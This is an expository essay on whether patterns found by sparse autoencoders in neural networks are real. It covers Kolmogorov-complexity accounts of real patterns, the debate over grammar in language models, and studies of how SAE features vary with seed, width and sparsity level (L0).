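One could try to exclude the coarse pattern because it adds nothing to the fine one. This idea comes from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who held that we should count a pattern as real only if we need it to reconstruct the data in full. Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, turned their idea into a definition using Kolmogorov complexity.

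The Kolmogorov complexity of a string S, written K(S), is the length of the shortest program that outputs S. The conditional complexity K(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S given another string T as input. If S is a recording of a conversation and T is a library of statistics about speech, K(S | T) is often smaller than K(S). A pattern P carries information about a data set D if K(D | P) is smaller than K(D).

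Suñé and Martínez call a pattern Q dispensable for D if there is a simpler pattern P, so that K(P) < K(Q), and Q adds no information about D once P is known, so that K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P). They count a pattern as real if it carries information about at least one data set for which it isn't dispensable. This definition allows for partial patterns, which are common in science. For example, biologists study CpG islands, which are stretches of DNA where one pair of bases is unusually frequent, even though a list of these islands isn't enough to reconstruct a genome.

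In their main example, Suñé and Martínez join three random strings of 200 megabytes each, A1, A2 and A3, to make A. The data set D is two copies of A. They also make a padded pattern, Q, from A1 and 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits.

| Pattern | Its own complexity (MB) | Further program needed to output D (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 200 | 400 |
| Q | 400 | 400 |
| A | 600 | almost 0 |

Q is dispensable because A1 is just as useful and half as complex. The definition excludes patterns like this, as intended.

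A1 is a coarse pattern and A is a fine pattern in the same data. A1 adds nothing for someone who already has A, so it meets the first condition for being dispensable. It doesn't meet the second, because A is more complex than A1. A isn't dispensable either, since someone who has only A1 still needs another 400 megabytes. Both patterns are therefore real.

Likewise, neither Jones's rule nor Brown's can replace the other. Jones's rule adds nothing to Brown's, but it is much simpler, so Brown's can't replace it. Jones's can't replace Brown's because the shortest program for the dots would take about 4,540 bits given Jones's rule, compared with about 2,578 given Brown's. The first figure assumes that there is no better rule, so that the program would still have to contain the rest of Brown's. A fine pattern can make a coarse one dispensable only if it is simpler, as when a short formula replaces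 a long list of special cases and covers more of them.

The definition accepts far more than two patterns in D. The first half of A1 is also real, because no simpler string contains the same information, and so is the first quarter. D therefore contains a long series of real patterns, each with a different remainder, but none of the patterns after A is needed to rebuild D.

If a sparse SAE's dictionary were part of a larger one, both could pass this test. Two dictionaries that divided the activations differently could also pass if each carried information the other lacked. Nobody can run the test exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. The result also depends on the choice of data. Suñé and Martínez point out that any random string becomes a real pattern if someone creates a data set containing two copies of it. They therefore require the data to come from actual research,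 but they leave open what qualifies.

### A ranking by total length

Gładziejewski ranks patterns by total description length, which is the number of bits needed for a model plus the number needed for the data once the receiver has the model. He applies it to the string 0110111001101110. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits, if we ignore the instruction to repeat, and gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets 2 digits wrong, for a total of 10, so the finer pattern ranks higher.

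Gładziejewski counts one bit per error to keep the example simple, but a receiver has to know which digits are wrong. Specifying 10 positions out of 16 takes about 13 bits, and specifying 2 takes about 7. With this code, both totals are about 15 bits, so the finer pattern loses its advantage. The amount of data can also change the order. On 9,000 dots, Brown's message is much shorter than Jones's. On a single frame of 900 dots, Jones's message takes 863 bits and Brown's takes 2,258, because the bits Brown saves on so few dots don't make up for the bits needed to state his rule. The more natural conclusion is that Brown's pattern becomes more worthwhile to state as the frames accumulate, not that it becomes more real. Gładziejewski doesn't use the measure to rank patterns by their reality, and he sets aside the question of which patterns are best.

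### Real patterns in language models

A recent exchange applies these ideas to language models. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argue that these models learn a good deal of grammar but don't make linguistic theory obsolete. Futrell and Mahowald treat grammatical notions such as "subject" as real patterns, which help explain and predict behaviour even if no part of a brain or network matches them neatly.

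Subject-verb agreement is an example. English speakers should say "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", but they sometimes say "is" because the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Futrell and Mahowald cite a human accuracy of 85% on sentences like this. So the rule that a verb agrees with its subject is a coarse description of what people do, with about 15% noise on such sentences. A finer description would also predict when people will make the verb agree with the nearer noun instead.

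In one of the commentaries published with the article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2026, the philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the language people produce or in their minds. They compare language with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Shapes emerge that move across the grid, and people can predict them without following every cell. They read Futrell and Mahowald as treating grammar like these shapes, as a simple description of something messy underneath, but suggest that grammar may instead be like the rules that produce the shapes.

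Nefdt and Ladyman also allow that several incompatible models may track different patterns for different scientific purposes, as happens in climate science. This is close to Dennett's view of Ella's two interpreters. They don't predict that interpretability research will find one correct description, and they say we don't yet know whether language models track the same patterns that are in speakers' heads.

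The philosopher Raphaël Millière considers "real pattern" too liberal a notion for interpretability, because many stable statistical regularities would qualify. He wants to single out algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that a network might actually carry out. Researchers can test for one by running a model on two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They then copy the part of the activation thought to encode this difference from one run into the other. If the predicted verb changes as the algorithm implies across many sentences, they have evidence that the model uses it.

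Any network would seem to carry out any algorithm if the mapping between them were complicated enough, much as the rock seemed to be a calculator. Millière therefore suggests allowing only fairly simple mappings and requiring the algorithm to predict how the network responds to new interventions and unfamiliar inputs. He expects such experiments to show whether language models have learned the procedures that linguists propose or different ones that produce similar sentences.

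In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald welcome these experiments but doubt that the answers will be so clean. They expect "shades of gray" about which algorithms a model uses, and they warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there. They prefer to compare grammar with beliefs. A person may believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to the belief. The belief still helps us predict what the person will say.

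Millière's test would exclude a regularity that plays no part in the network's computation, but it is less useful for choosing a level of detail. An algorithm that includes the influence of the nearer noun should predict the results of more interventions correctly than one that doesn't, and a complete copy of the network would predict all of them. If accuracy is the only measure, more detail never counts against an algorithm, so researchers still have to decide how much complexity to accept for each extra correct prediction.

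### Which proposals produce a ranking?

| Criterion | Verdict on Jones and Brown | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Any component of the data is real | Equally real | Nothing |
| The pattern is evidence of a phenomenon | Depends on how the dots arose | Patterns with no phenomenon behind them |
| A short program can interpret the system | Depends on the tolerance for error | Contrived interpretations |
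| No simpler pattern makes it dispensable | Both real | Padded or redundant patterns |
| The total description is shortest | Brown on ten frames, Jones on one | Nothing by itself, since it only orders patterns |
| It predicts the results of interventions | Brown, if detail costs nothing | Regularities with no causal role |

Only the last two criteria rank noise levels without requiring a tolerance or knowledge of how the data arose, and neither gives a convincing ranking of reality. The ranking by total length changes with the amount of data, and accuracy under intervention favours detail without limit. The other criteria mostly exclude bad patterns, and they would accept both a coarse SAE and a finer one if the finer one simply extended the coarser. Whether trained SAEs are related in this way is an empirical question.

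## Do sparse autoencoders trained at different settings find the same features?

An SAE begins training with random numbers in its matrices, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Two SAEs with the same width, L0 and training data can end up with different dictionaries just because their seeds differ. This difference is the baseline for comparing sparsity levels, because a change in L0 can explain only the mismatch beyond it. Most of the direct evidence is about seed and width, and there are few measurements of the overlap between dictionaries that differ only in L0.

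### A new seed and nothing else

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional activations nearly always have similarities within about 0.1 of zero, so a similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is very unlikely to arise by chance.

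The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

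The baseline also depends on the settings. Overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the width or k, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same across seeds, although latents that activate frequently and have a clear meaning tend to be stable.

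### Changing L0 at a fixed width

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) mainly study width in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, but they also provide some figures for L0. They trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which turn a whole text into a single vector. As controls, they retrained some SAEs at the same width with a larger k, and some of the Gemini SAEs with a new seed. They then counted the decoder directions that matched one to one between SAEs with a similarity of at least 0.7.

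| Width | k values compared | Matched across k, Gemini | Matched across k, Nemotron | Matched across seeds, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 and 128 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 and 128 | 72.0% | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 and 128 | 50.3% | 55.5% | 54.5% |

At the two smaller widths, quadrupling k lowered the match rate on Gemini to about 15 percentage points below the rate for a new seed. At a width of 32,768, doubling k lowered it to only about 4 points below. Nearly half of the directions at that width fail to match across seeds, so the sparsity level accounts for little of the mismatch. The SAEs with different k may also have had different seeds, which is another reason to read the columns together. These results come from only a few pairs of SAEs trained on vectors for whole texts, and they may differ for a language model's activations at each token.

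Comparing latents by their directions also misses changes in when they fire. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They looked for latents that track the first letter of a word, because the right answer is easy to check. At a low L0, the best latent for a letter rarely fired on words starting with other letters, but it missed many words starting with the right one. At a high L0, the best latent missed fewer words but fired on more words starting with other letters. Different seeds can't explain this, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed.

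### Splitting and absorption

One of the changes that Chanin and colleagues measured is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and tokens starting with a capital "L", while a different SAE might have a single latent for both. This does little harm, because either latent indicates that the token starts with the letter, and some people will want to know the case as well.

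Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another of the SAEs, one latent fires on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A second latent fires on "short" instead, and its direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This second latent fires about five times as strongly as the general one would, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the second latent, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. If they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that appears to track it was inactive.

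The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. The word "short" always starts with S, so a straightforward code would use two active latents for it. If the "short" latent's direction is the sum of the "short" and "starts with S" directions, one active latent gives the same reconstruction, and a penalty of λ per active latent makes the loss lower by λ. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, its latent absorbed the other's direction. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, and it was more common at lower L0 and greater width. Splitting was also more common at lower L0.

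Peng and colleagues found that splitting can reverse as width increases. At a width of 512, the Gemini SAE had a general latent that fired on nearly all words starting with "a". At 2,048, the nearest equivalent fired on only 24% of words starting with "ab", and those words had a separate latent. At 131,072, a general latent fired on 95% of the "ab" words, alongside the separate one. The drop in the general latent's coverage disappeared when they gave the narrower SAEs the same k as the widest. Some of the splitting that people attribute to width may therefore come from an L0 that is too low for the width.

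### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made the fullest comparison of widths in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested completeness with a method called SAE stitching on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

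Stitching means adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the smaller SAE was missing that information, and Leask and colleagues call the latent novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2, or below 0.4 for Gemma.

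By this rule, 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE were novel relative to the SAE with 768 latents. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was higher than the larger one's by 0.77 where this latent was active and by 0.48 where it was inactive. Leask and colleagues then moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents raised L0, while swapping in reconstruction latents lowered it on average, because the larger SAEs described similar information with fewer active latents. Both kinds of change reduced the error on average.

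A new seed would also produce some latents that look novel, but this probably accounts for little of the 43%. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier results in which small GPT-2 SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents across seeds. The comparison doesn't quite isolate width, because the GPT-2 SAEs all had the same sparsity penalty and L0 rose from 35.2 to 39.5 when the width doubled from 768 to 1,536.

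To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. This meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a few "meta-latents". They applied one with 2,304 meta-latents to a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, using about four meta-latents per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

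The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so many latents in the large SAE are roughly combinations of latents from a smaller one. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain something that "famous German scientist" leaves out. Like any SAE, a meta-SAE also returns a short list of parts whether or not the thing it describes is made of parts.

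Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of features that can't be broken down. They advised researchers to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task, though they had no method to predict which would. They remained unsure whether such canonical units exist.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about larger SAEs. About 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is compatible with the results on GPT-2, since a larger SAE can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add thousands more. But Peng and colleagues expect large SAEs with a suitable L0 to separate combinations into stable parts, while Leask and colleagues expect larger SAEs to contain more combinations. Leask and colleagues didn't test very large SAEs, and Peng and colleagues didn't use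 activations from inside a language model, so neither study rules out the other's view.

### Training dictionaries to agree

Researchers have also tried to make dictionaries more consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAE researchers should prioritize this. They measure consistency as the average cosine similarity between the best-matched latents of two SAEs, and TopK SAEs on a language model reached about 0.80. This score can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents match.

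In an artificial test with 16 known features, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs with k = 3 recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with a standard penalty. But Paulo and Belrose found that on real models, TopK SAEs were less consistent across seeds than SAEs with an L1 penalty. A method that recovers known features well under ideal conditions may therefore depend heavily on the seed when the number of features and the number active at a time are unknown.

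A small change in the training objective can greatly increase how many features two SAEs share, even when sparsity and reconstruction error barely change. Delisle and Tan studied gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. On GPT-2, two SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 11% of their 50 most important latents. Adding a penalty on the strengths used for reconstruction raised the overlap to 98%, while L0 rose only from 56.8 to 59.9 and the error fell slightly.

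Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, keep several levels of detail in one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the first m of them to rebuild the activation on their own, for several values of m:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the chosen values of m

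Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and a small extra term revives inactive latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to produce a reconstruction without the others, so that reconstruction would be worse if a later, specific latent covered "short" in place of a general latent in the first group.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. It would fall below BatchTopK on a standard frontier plot, even though its general latents have fewer gaps.

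The levels in a Matryoshka SAE share features because training makes each level extend the one before. Separately trained Matryoshka SAEs can still find different features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared dictionaries on the vision model DINOv2 and found that matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.67 for Matryoshka SAEs at one width and 0.43 at another, both with an L0 of 32.

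### Refinements, recombinations and conflicts

Jones and Brown's bets on the dots and their interpretations of Ella help sort these differences. Some are refinements, in which one dictionary keeps the information in another and adds detail. The "make sure" latent is a clear example, and so is the split between lower-case "l" and capital "L", because anyone with both latents can recover the broader one by checking whether either fires. These cases resemble the bets on the dots because both dictionaries can be right.

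Other differences are recombinations, in which two dictionaries divide much the same information along different directions, as Smith's two SAEs for coloured shapes do. Absorption is similar, because the "short" latent combines a word with its first letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that even small correlations between features cause mixing when L0 is too low. These cases look like the interpretations of Ella, because neither dictionary extends the other. But if both dictionaries rebuild the same activations, they don't differ in what they leave out as noise, and someone who knows both can translate between them. That makes them closer to Davidson's two temperature scales. The differences matter more when people use single latents to make predictions. Someone who relies on the "starts with S" latent will be wrong about "short" unless they know the translation.

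Recombination may also explain part of the disagreement between seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) attributes instability to SAEs learning different directions within the same subspace from run to run. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with the directions north and east, while another uses north-east and north-west. None of the four directions would pass a strict matching test, although both pairs span the same plane.

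The remaining cases are conflicts, where two dictionaries leave different parts of the activations in the residual and neither is consistently more accurate. These are the closest equivalent to the interpretations of Ella. The best candidates are two SAEs with the same width and L0 but different seeds, since their errors should be about equal. SAEs at different sparsity levels usually have different errors, so we can at least say that one accounts for more of the activations.

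A comparison between sparsity levels probably contains all of these differences. Peng and colleagues count the directions that fail to match across k, but they don't sort them by type, so we can't say how many are just extra detail. The seed baseline shows that some of the mismatch between two sparsity levels isn't due to sparsity. Much of the same mismatch would appear between two SAEs trained at the same L0 with different seeds.

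### Persistence as a sign of reality

The philosopher William Wimsatt, whose anteater example Dennett uses, argued in 1981 that we have good reason to consider something real if we can detect it in several independent ways. He called this robustness. It is a reason to trust SAE latents that reappear when the seed, width or sparsity changes. Song and colleagues similarly argue that a feature found in many runs is more likely to be a stable abstraction than an artefact of one run.

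The argument depends on the SAEs being independent. Suppose a new SAE has a 90% chance of finding a particular real feature and a 20% chance of producing a particular spurious one. Each independent SAE that contains a latent then multiplies the odds that the latent is real by 4.5, and four of them multiply the odds by about 410. But if the training method itself produces the spurious latent, every SAE will contain it, and the last three add no evidence.

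Absorption could produce the same artifact across many seeds and sparsity levels, because it lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another. For example, a latent for "starts with S, except in 'short'" could appear in many of these runs. The exception would come from the sparsity penalty, because the model itself treats "short" as a word starting with S.

SAEs may have other biases in common. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that encoders that compute all the strengths in one step favour dictionaries of nearly perpendicular directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found the same pattern in vision models. SAEs that use matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, learned directions that overlapped more. Standard SAEs might therefore learn the same nearly perpendicular directions because of how their encoders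 work.

A feature can also appear in SAEs at different sparsity levels because researchers copied it from one to another. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) repeatedly trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and kept the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds they had a core of 197 latents. They then copied the encoder directions of these latents into new SAEs at several sparsity levels and froze them. Their results are evidence that the directions stay useful at different sparsity levels, but not that new SAEs would learn them without the copying.

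Peng and colleagues ran a harder test by training SAEs on different collections of text. These SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The directions found by principal component analysis, which looks for those with the most variance, overlapped by at most 15%, so similarity between the collections can't fully explain the SAEs' overlap. They also compared Gemini with Nemotron, using correlations between the latents' activity because the two models' directions aren't comparable. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents matched at a correlation of 0.7. A quirk of one model can't explain this agreement, but a bias of the method could still have contributed, because the SAEs all used TopK and the same kind of encoder.

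Failure to persist is weak evidence that a feature is unreal. If a network has more rare features than an SAE has latents, different training runs may find different subsets of them. In the larger SAEs of Peng and colleagues, latents that fired more often were much more likely to persist, so persistence partly measures how common a feature is. The latent for country names in Supreme Court citations could track something real in Pythia even if most SAEs miss it.

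We also can't use persistence to choose between two sparsity levels. At a width of 4,096, 72% of the Gemini directions matched between k = 32 and k = 128. If persistence is a sign of reality, we have reason to trust those directions, but both dictionaries contain them. The dictionaries differ in the remaining 28%, and this comparison gives no reason to trust one dictionary's unmatched directions over the other's.

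## If a network has a fixed set of features, is one sparsity level correct?

No list of a language model's features exists, so researchers can't use one to check which of two differing SAEs has a direction right. They can instead make artificial activations from features they choose, so that they know the true L0, which is the average number of features present on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs trained on small artificial models recover the features at the true L0 but not at other values. They argue that language model SAEs also have a correct L0, and that most published SAEs have an L0 below it.

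### Five features, two at a time

Their smallest model has five features, each a direction in a 20-dimensional space and all perpendicular to one another. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered the L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average over a batch. They started this SAE at the correct dictionary, so that a failure to find it couldn't explain the result, but training moved the SAE away. The latents for the last four features each gained a component of the first feature, but no component of one another. With a negative correlation, that component was negative, and with no correlation, the latents didn't gain one. Below an L0 of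 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

The negative components are especially worrying in language, where most topics rarely appear together. A latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature, only because texts about one are seldom about the other.

### Five, eleven and eighteen active latents

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

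Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents mixed the features. A training method that always returned the true features would therefore rank below one that mixed them on a frontier plot. This is a serious objection to ranking training methods by frontier plots at a low L0.

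The L0 at the start of training matters too. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 ended with the correct features, while one that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect ones. So an SAE can have the correct L0 and still have incorrect latents.

### Why a low L0 rewards mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain the mixing with two features and one active latent. Suppose 40% of inputs contain feature 1 alone, 40% contain both features at strength 1, and the rest contain neither. A latent that points along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever both are present, so the average error is 0.4. If the latent instead mixes features 1 and 2 in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, the error is about 0.31 when feature 1 is alone and 0.08 when both are present, and the average falls to 0.15. If the SAE had a second latent, it could point that latent along the sum of the two features. A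 single active latent would then reconstruct every input exactly, much as the absorbed "short" latent takes the place of two.

Their general theorem covers any number of perpendicular features. It assumes a TopK SAE that has no bias terms and uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. Suppose the SAE starts with the correct dictionary, and on some inputs latent i fires while feature j is present but doesn't make the top K. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε reduces the squared error on those inputs by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On other inputs the tilt can add error, but only in proportion to ε².

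With both strengths at 1, a tilt of 0.1 removes 0.198 of error on inputs where feature j was missing and adds at most 0.020 on other inputs. A tilt of 0.01 removes 0.020 and adds at most 0.0002. Because the added error shrinks faster than the removed error, a small enough tilt lowers the average error, however rare the inputs missing feature j are. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training will move away from it even when it starts there.

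The theorem applies whenever some input contains more than K features, so it can apply even when L0 is not below its true value. Inputs in the 50-feature model contain 11 features on average, so some must contain 12 or more, and training a plain TopK SAE with K = 11 would still favor mixing features. BatchTopK mostly avoids this by giving more latents to inputs with more features. Plain TopK avoids it once K reaches the largest number of features that ever appear together, which may be far above the average.

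There is no comparable pressure when L0 is too high. The correct dictionary can then reconstruct everything, but the SAE can activate more latents than it needs, and reconstruction error does little to control how it uses the extra ones. Something similar happens when the SAE is too wide. The authors' reply under *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, the forum version of the argument, describes SAEs that learned a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle", duplicated latents, or left the extra latents dead.

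### The price of pure latents

Mencattini and colleagues add a third quantity, polysemanticity, to the rate (L0) and the distortion (squared error). For each latent, they take the squared cosine similarity with the closest true concept and subtract it from 1, then average over the latents. A latent that points along one concept scores 0, and a latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5. Their rate–distortion–polysemanticity function is

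R*(D₀, P₀) = the lowest L0 of any SAE with error at most D₀ and polysemanticity at most P₀.

They prove that lowering P₀ can never lower R*. This follows from the definition, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of those can't be better than the best of the full set. The proof works whatever P measures, so it doesn't show whether requiring pure latents raises R*.

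Their toy model does. In it, the concepts are perpendicular and always have strength 1, a latent either contains a concept in full or not at all, and the SAE has no offsets. If each latent represents one concept, then

D + R = the average number of concepts present.

Each concept that is present either has an active latent, which adds 1 to L0, or lacks one, which adds 1 to the squared error. This rule doesn't hold for a latent that combines two concepts, because it can reconstruct both while adding only 1 to L0.

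Suppose the concepts are "dog", "barking" and "rain", and the SAE has only two latents. Its best pure dictionary represents "dog" and "rain", the two most common concepts. The alternative has one latent that fires when "dog" and "barking" are both present, and one for "rain".

| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Error with "dog", "rain" | Error with "dog and barking", "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
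| Dog | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, barking | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, rain | 2% | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, barking, rain | 4% | 1 | 0 |
| Barking | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| None | 38% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.26** | **0.14** |
| **Average L0** | | **0.66** | **0.54** |

The pure dictionary's total is 0.26 + 0.66 = 0.92, the average number of concepts present. The mixed dictionary has less error and a lower L0, and its total is only 0.68. Using pure latents here means more error, a higher L0 or a wider SAE.

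Mencattini and colleagues derive the general condition. When two latents may be active, mixing concept i into the latent for concept j beats the pure dictionary of j and k if

p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk,

where p_ij is the probability that exactly i and j are present, and so on. With barking as i and dog as j, this is 0.24 > 0.12. The left side covers the inputs with j that also contain i, and the right side covers the inputs with j that don't. So the mixture wins if i is present on more than half of the inputs that contain j.

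### Correlation or joint occurrence?

Mencattini and colleagues use this inequality to correct Chanin's earlier work on "feature hedging", in which an SAE mixes correlated features because it has too few latents to represent them separately. They argue that joint occurrence causes the mixing and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. The inequality supports this. Suppose j and k are each present on 70% of inputs and i on 60%, all independently. Then i is present on 60% of the inputs that contain j, and the SAE should mix the two even though their correlation is zero. If instead i is present on 40% of the inputs that contain j and almost never appears without j, the correlation is strong, but the inequality favors the pure dictionary.

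Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that their theorem requires only that the features occur together. But their trained SAEs didn't mix uncorrelated features, and mixed in a negative component when the correlation was negative. The theorem predicts neither result, since it always favours a tilt towards the missing feature.

The fixed offset that a trained SAE adds to every reconstruction probably explains the difference. Suppose features i and j are independent, each is present on half of all inputs, and an SAE's only latent fires when i is present. Without an offset, the SAE does best if this latent also writes half a unit of j, since j is there half the time. With an offset, the SAE can add that half unit to every reconstruction, so the latent should add none of j. If j is present on 80% of inputs with i and 20% of those without, the best offset is 0.2 and the latent should add 0.6. If we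 swap the percentages, the latent should subtract 0.6. Both theories assume an SAE without an offset, so in them the amount of j that the latent writes depends on how often i and j occur together. The SAEs people train have an offset, which makes that amount depend on the correlation between i and j instead.

The dispute matters less than it seems for sparse features. If feature i is present on 1% of all inputs but on more than half of those with feature j, the two are strongly correlated anyway.

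### A plateau at the true L0

The law D + R also implies that, in such a model, many sparsity penalties should lead to the same L0. If all latents must be pure, each firing lowers the error by 1 and adds λ to the penalty. The best SAE therefore represents every concept its width allows when λ is between 0 and 1, and none when λ is above 1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found such a plateau when they trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature model. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. This is one of the more persuasive signs that a true L0 can be found from the activations alone, because the training didn't specify how many features to expect. But the plateau requires the features to be clearly stronger than whatever remains in the data after the SAE has found them all. If a network's features came in every strength down to zero, each small reduction in λ would admit a few more of them,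 and L0 would rise steadily.

In Bussmann and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Small, L0 seems to rise steadily as λ falls rather than plateau. They had to cut λ by slightly more than half each time they doubled L0, up to an L0 of 64. A plateau could still exist at a higher L0, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect it.

### Harder artificial models

The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the model with 50 features. Such an SAE should represent the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are present at a time on average. Its latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, though they still contained some of the features that had no latent of their own. The correct L0 for the same 50 features is therefore 11 at one width and 7.6 at another. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a forum post about these toy models, claims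 more strongly that the only valid L0 is "the true L0 of the underlying distribution". That can be right only for SAEs wide enough to represent every feature.

This matters for language models because their SAEs are probably always too narrow. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reproduced that situation in a much larger artificial model, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, while the SAEs have only 4,096 latents. The features have random correlations and a hierarchy in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can appear only with its parent, "dog". Some features are far more common than others, and the true L0 is 34.

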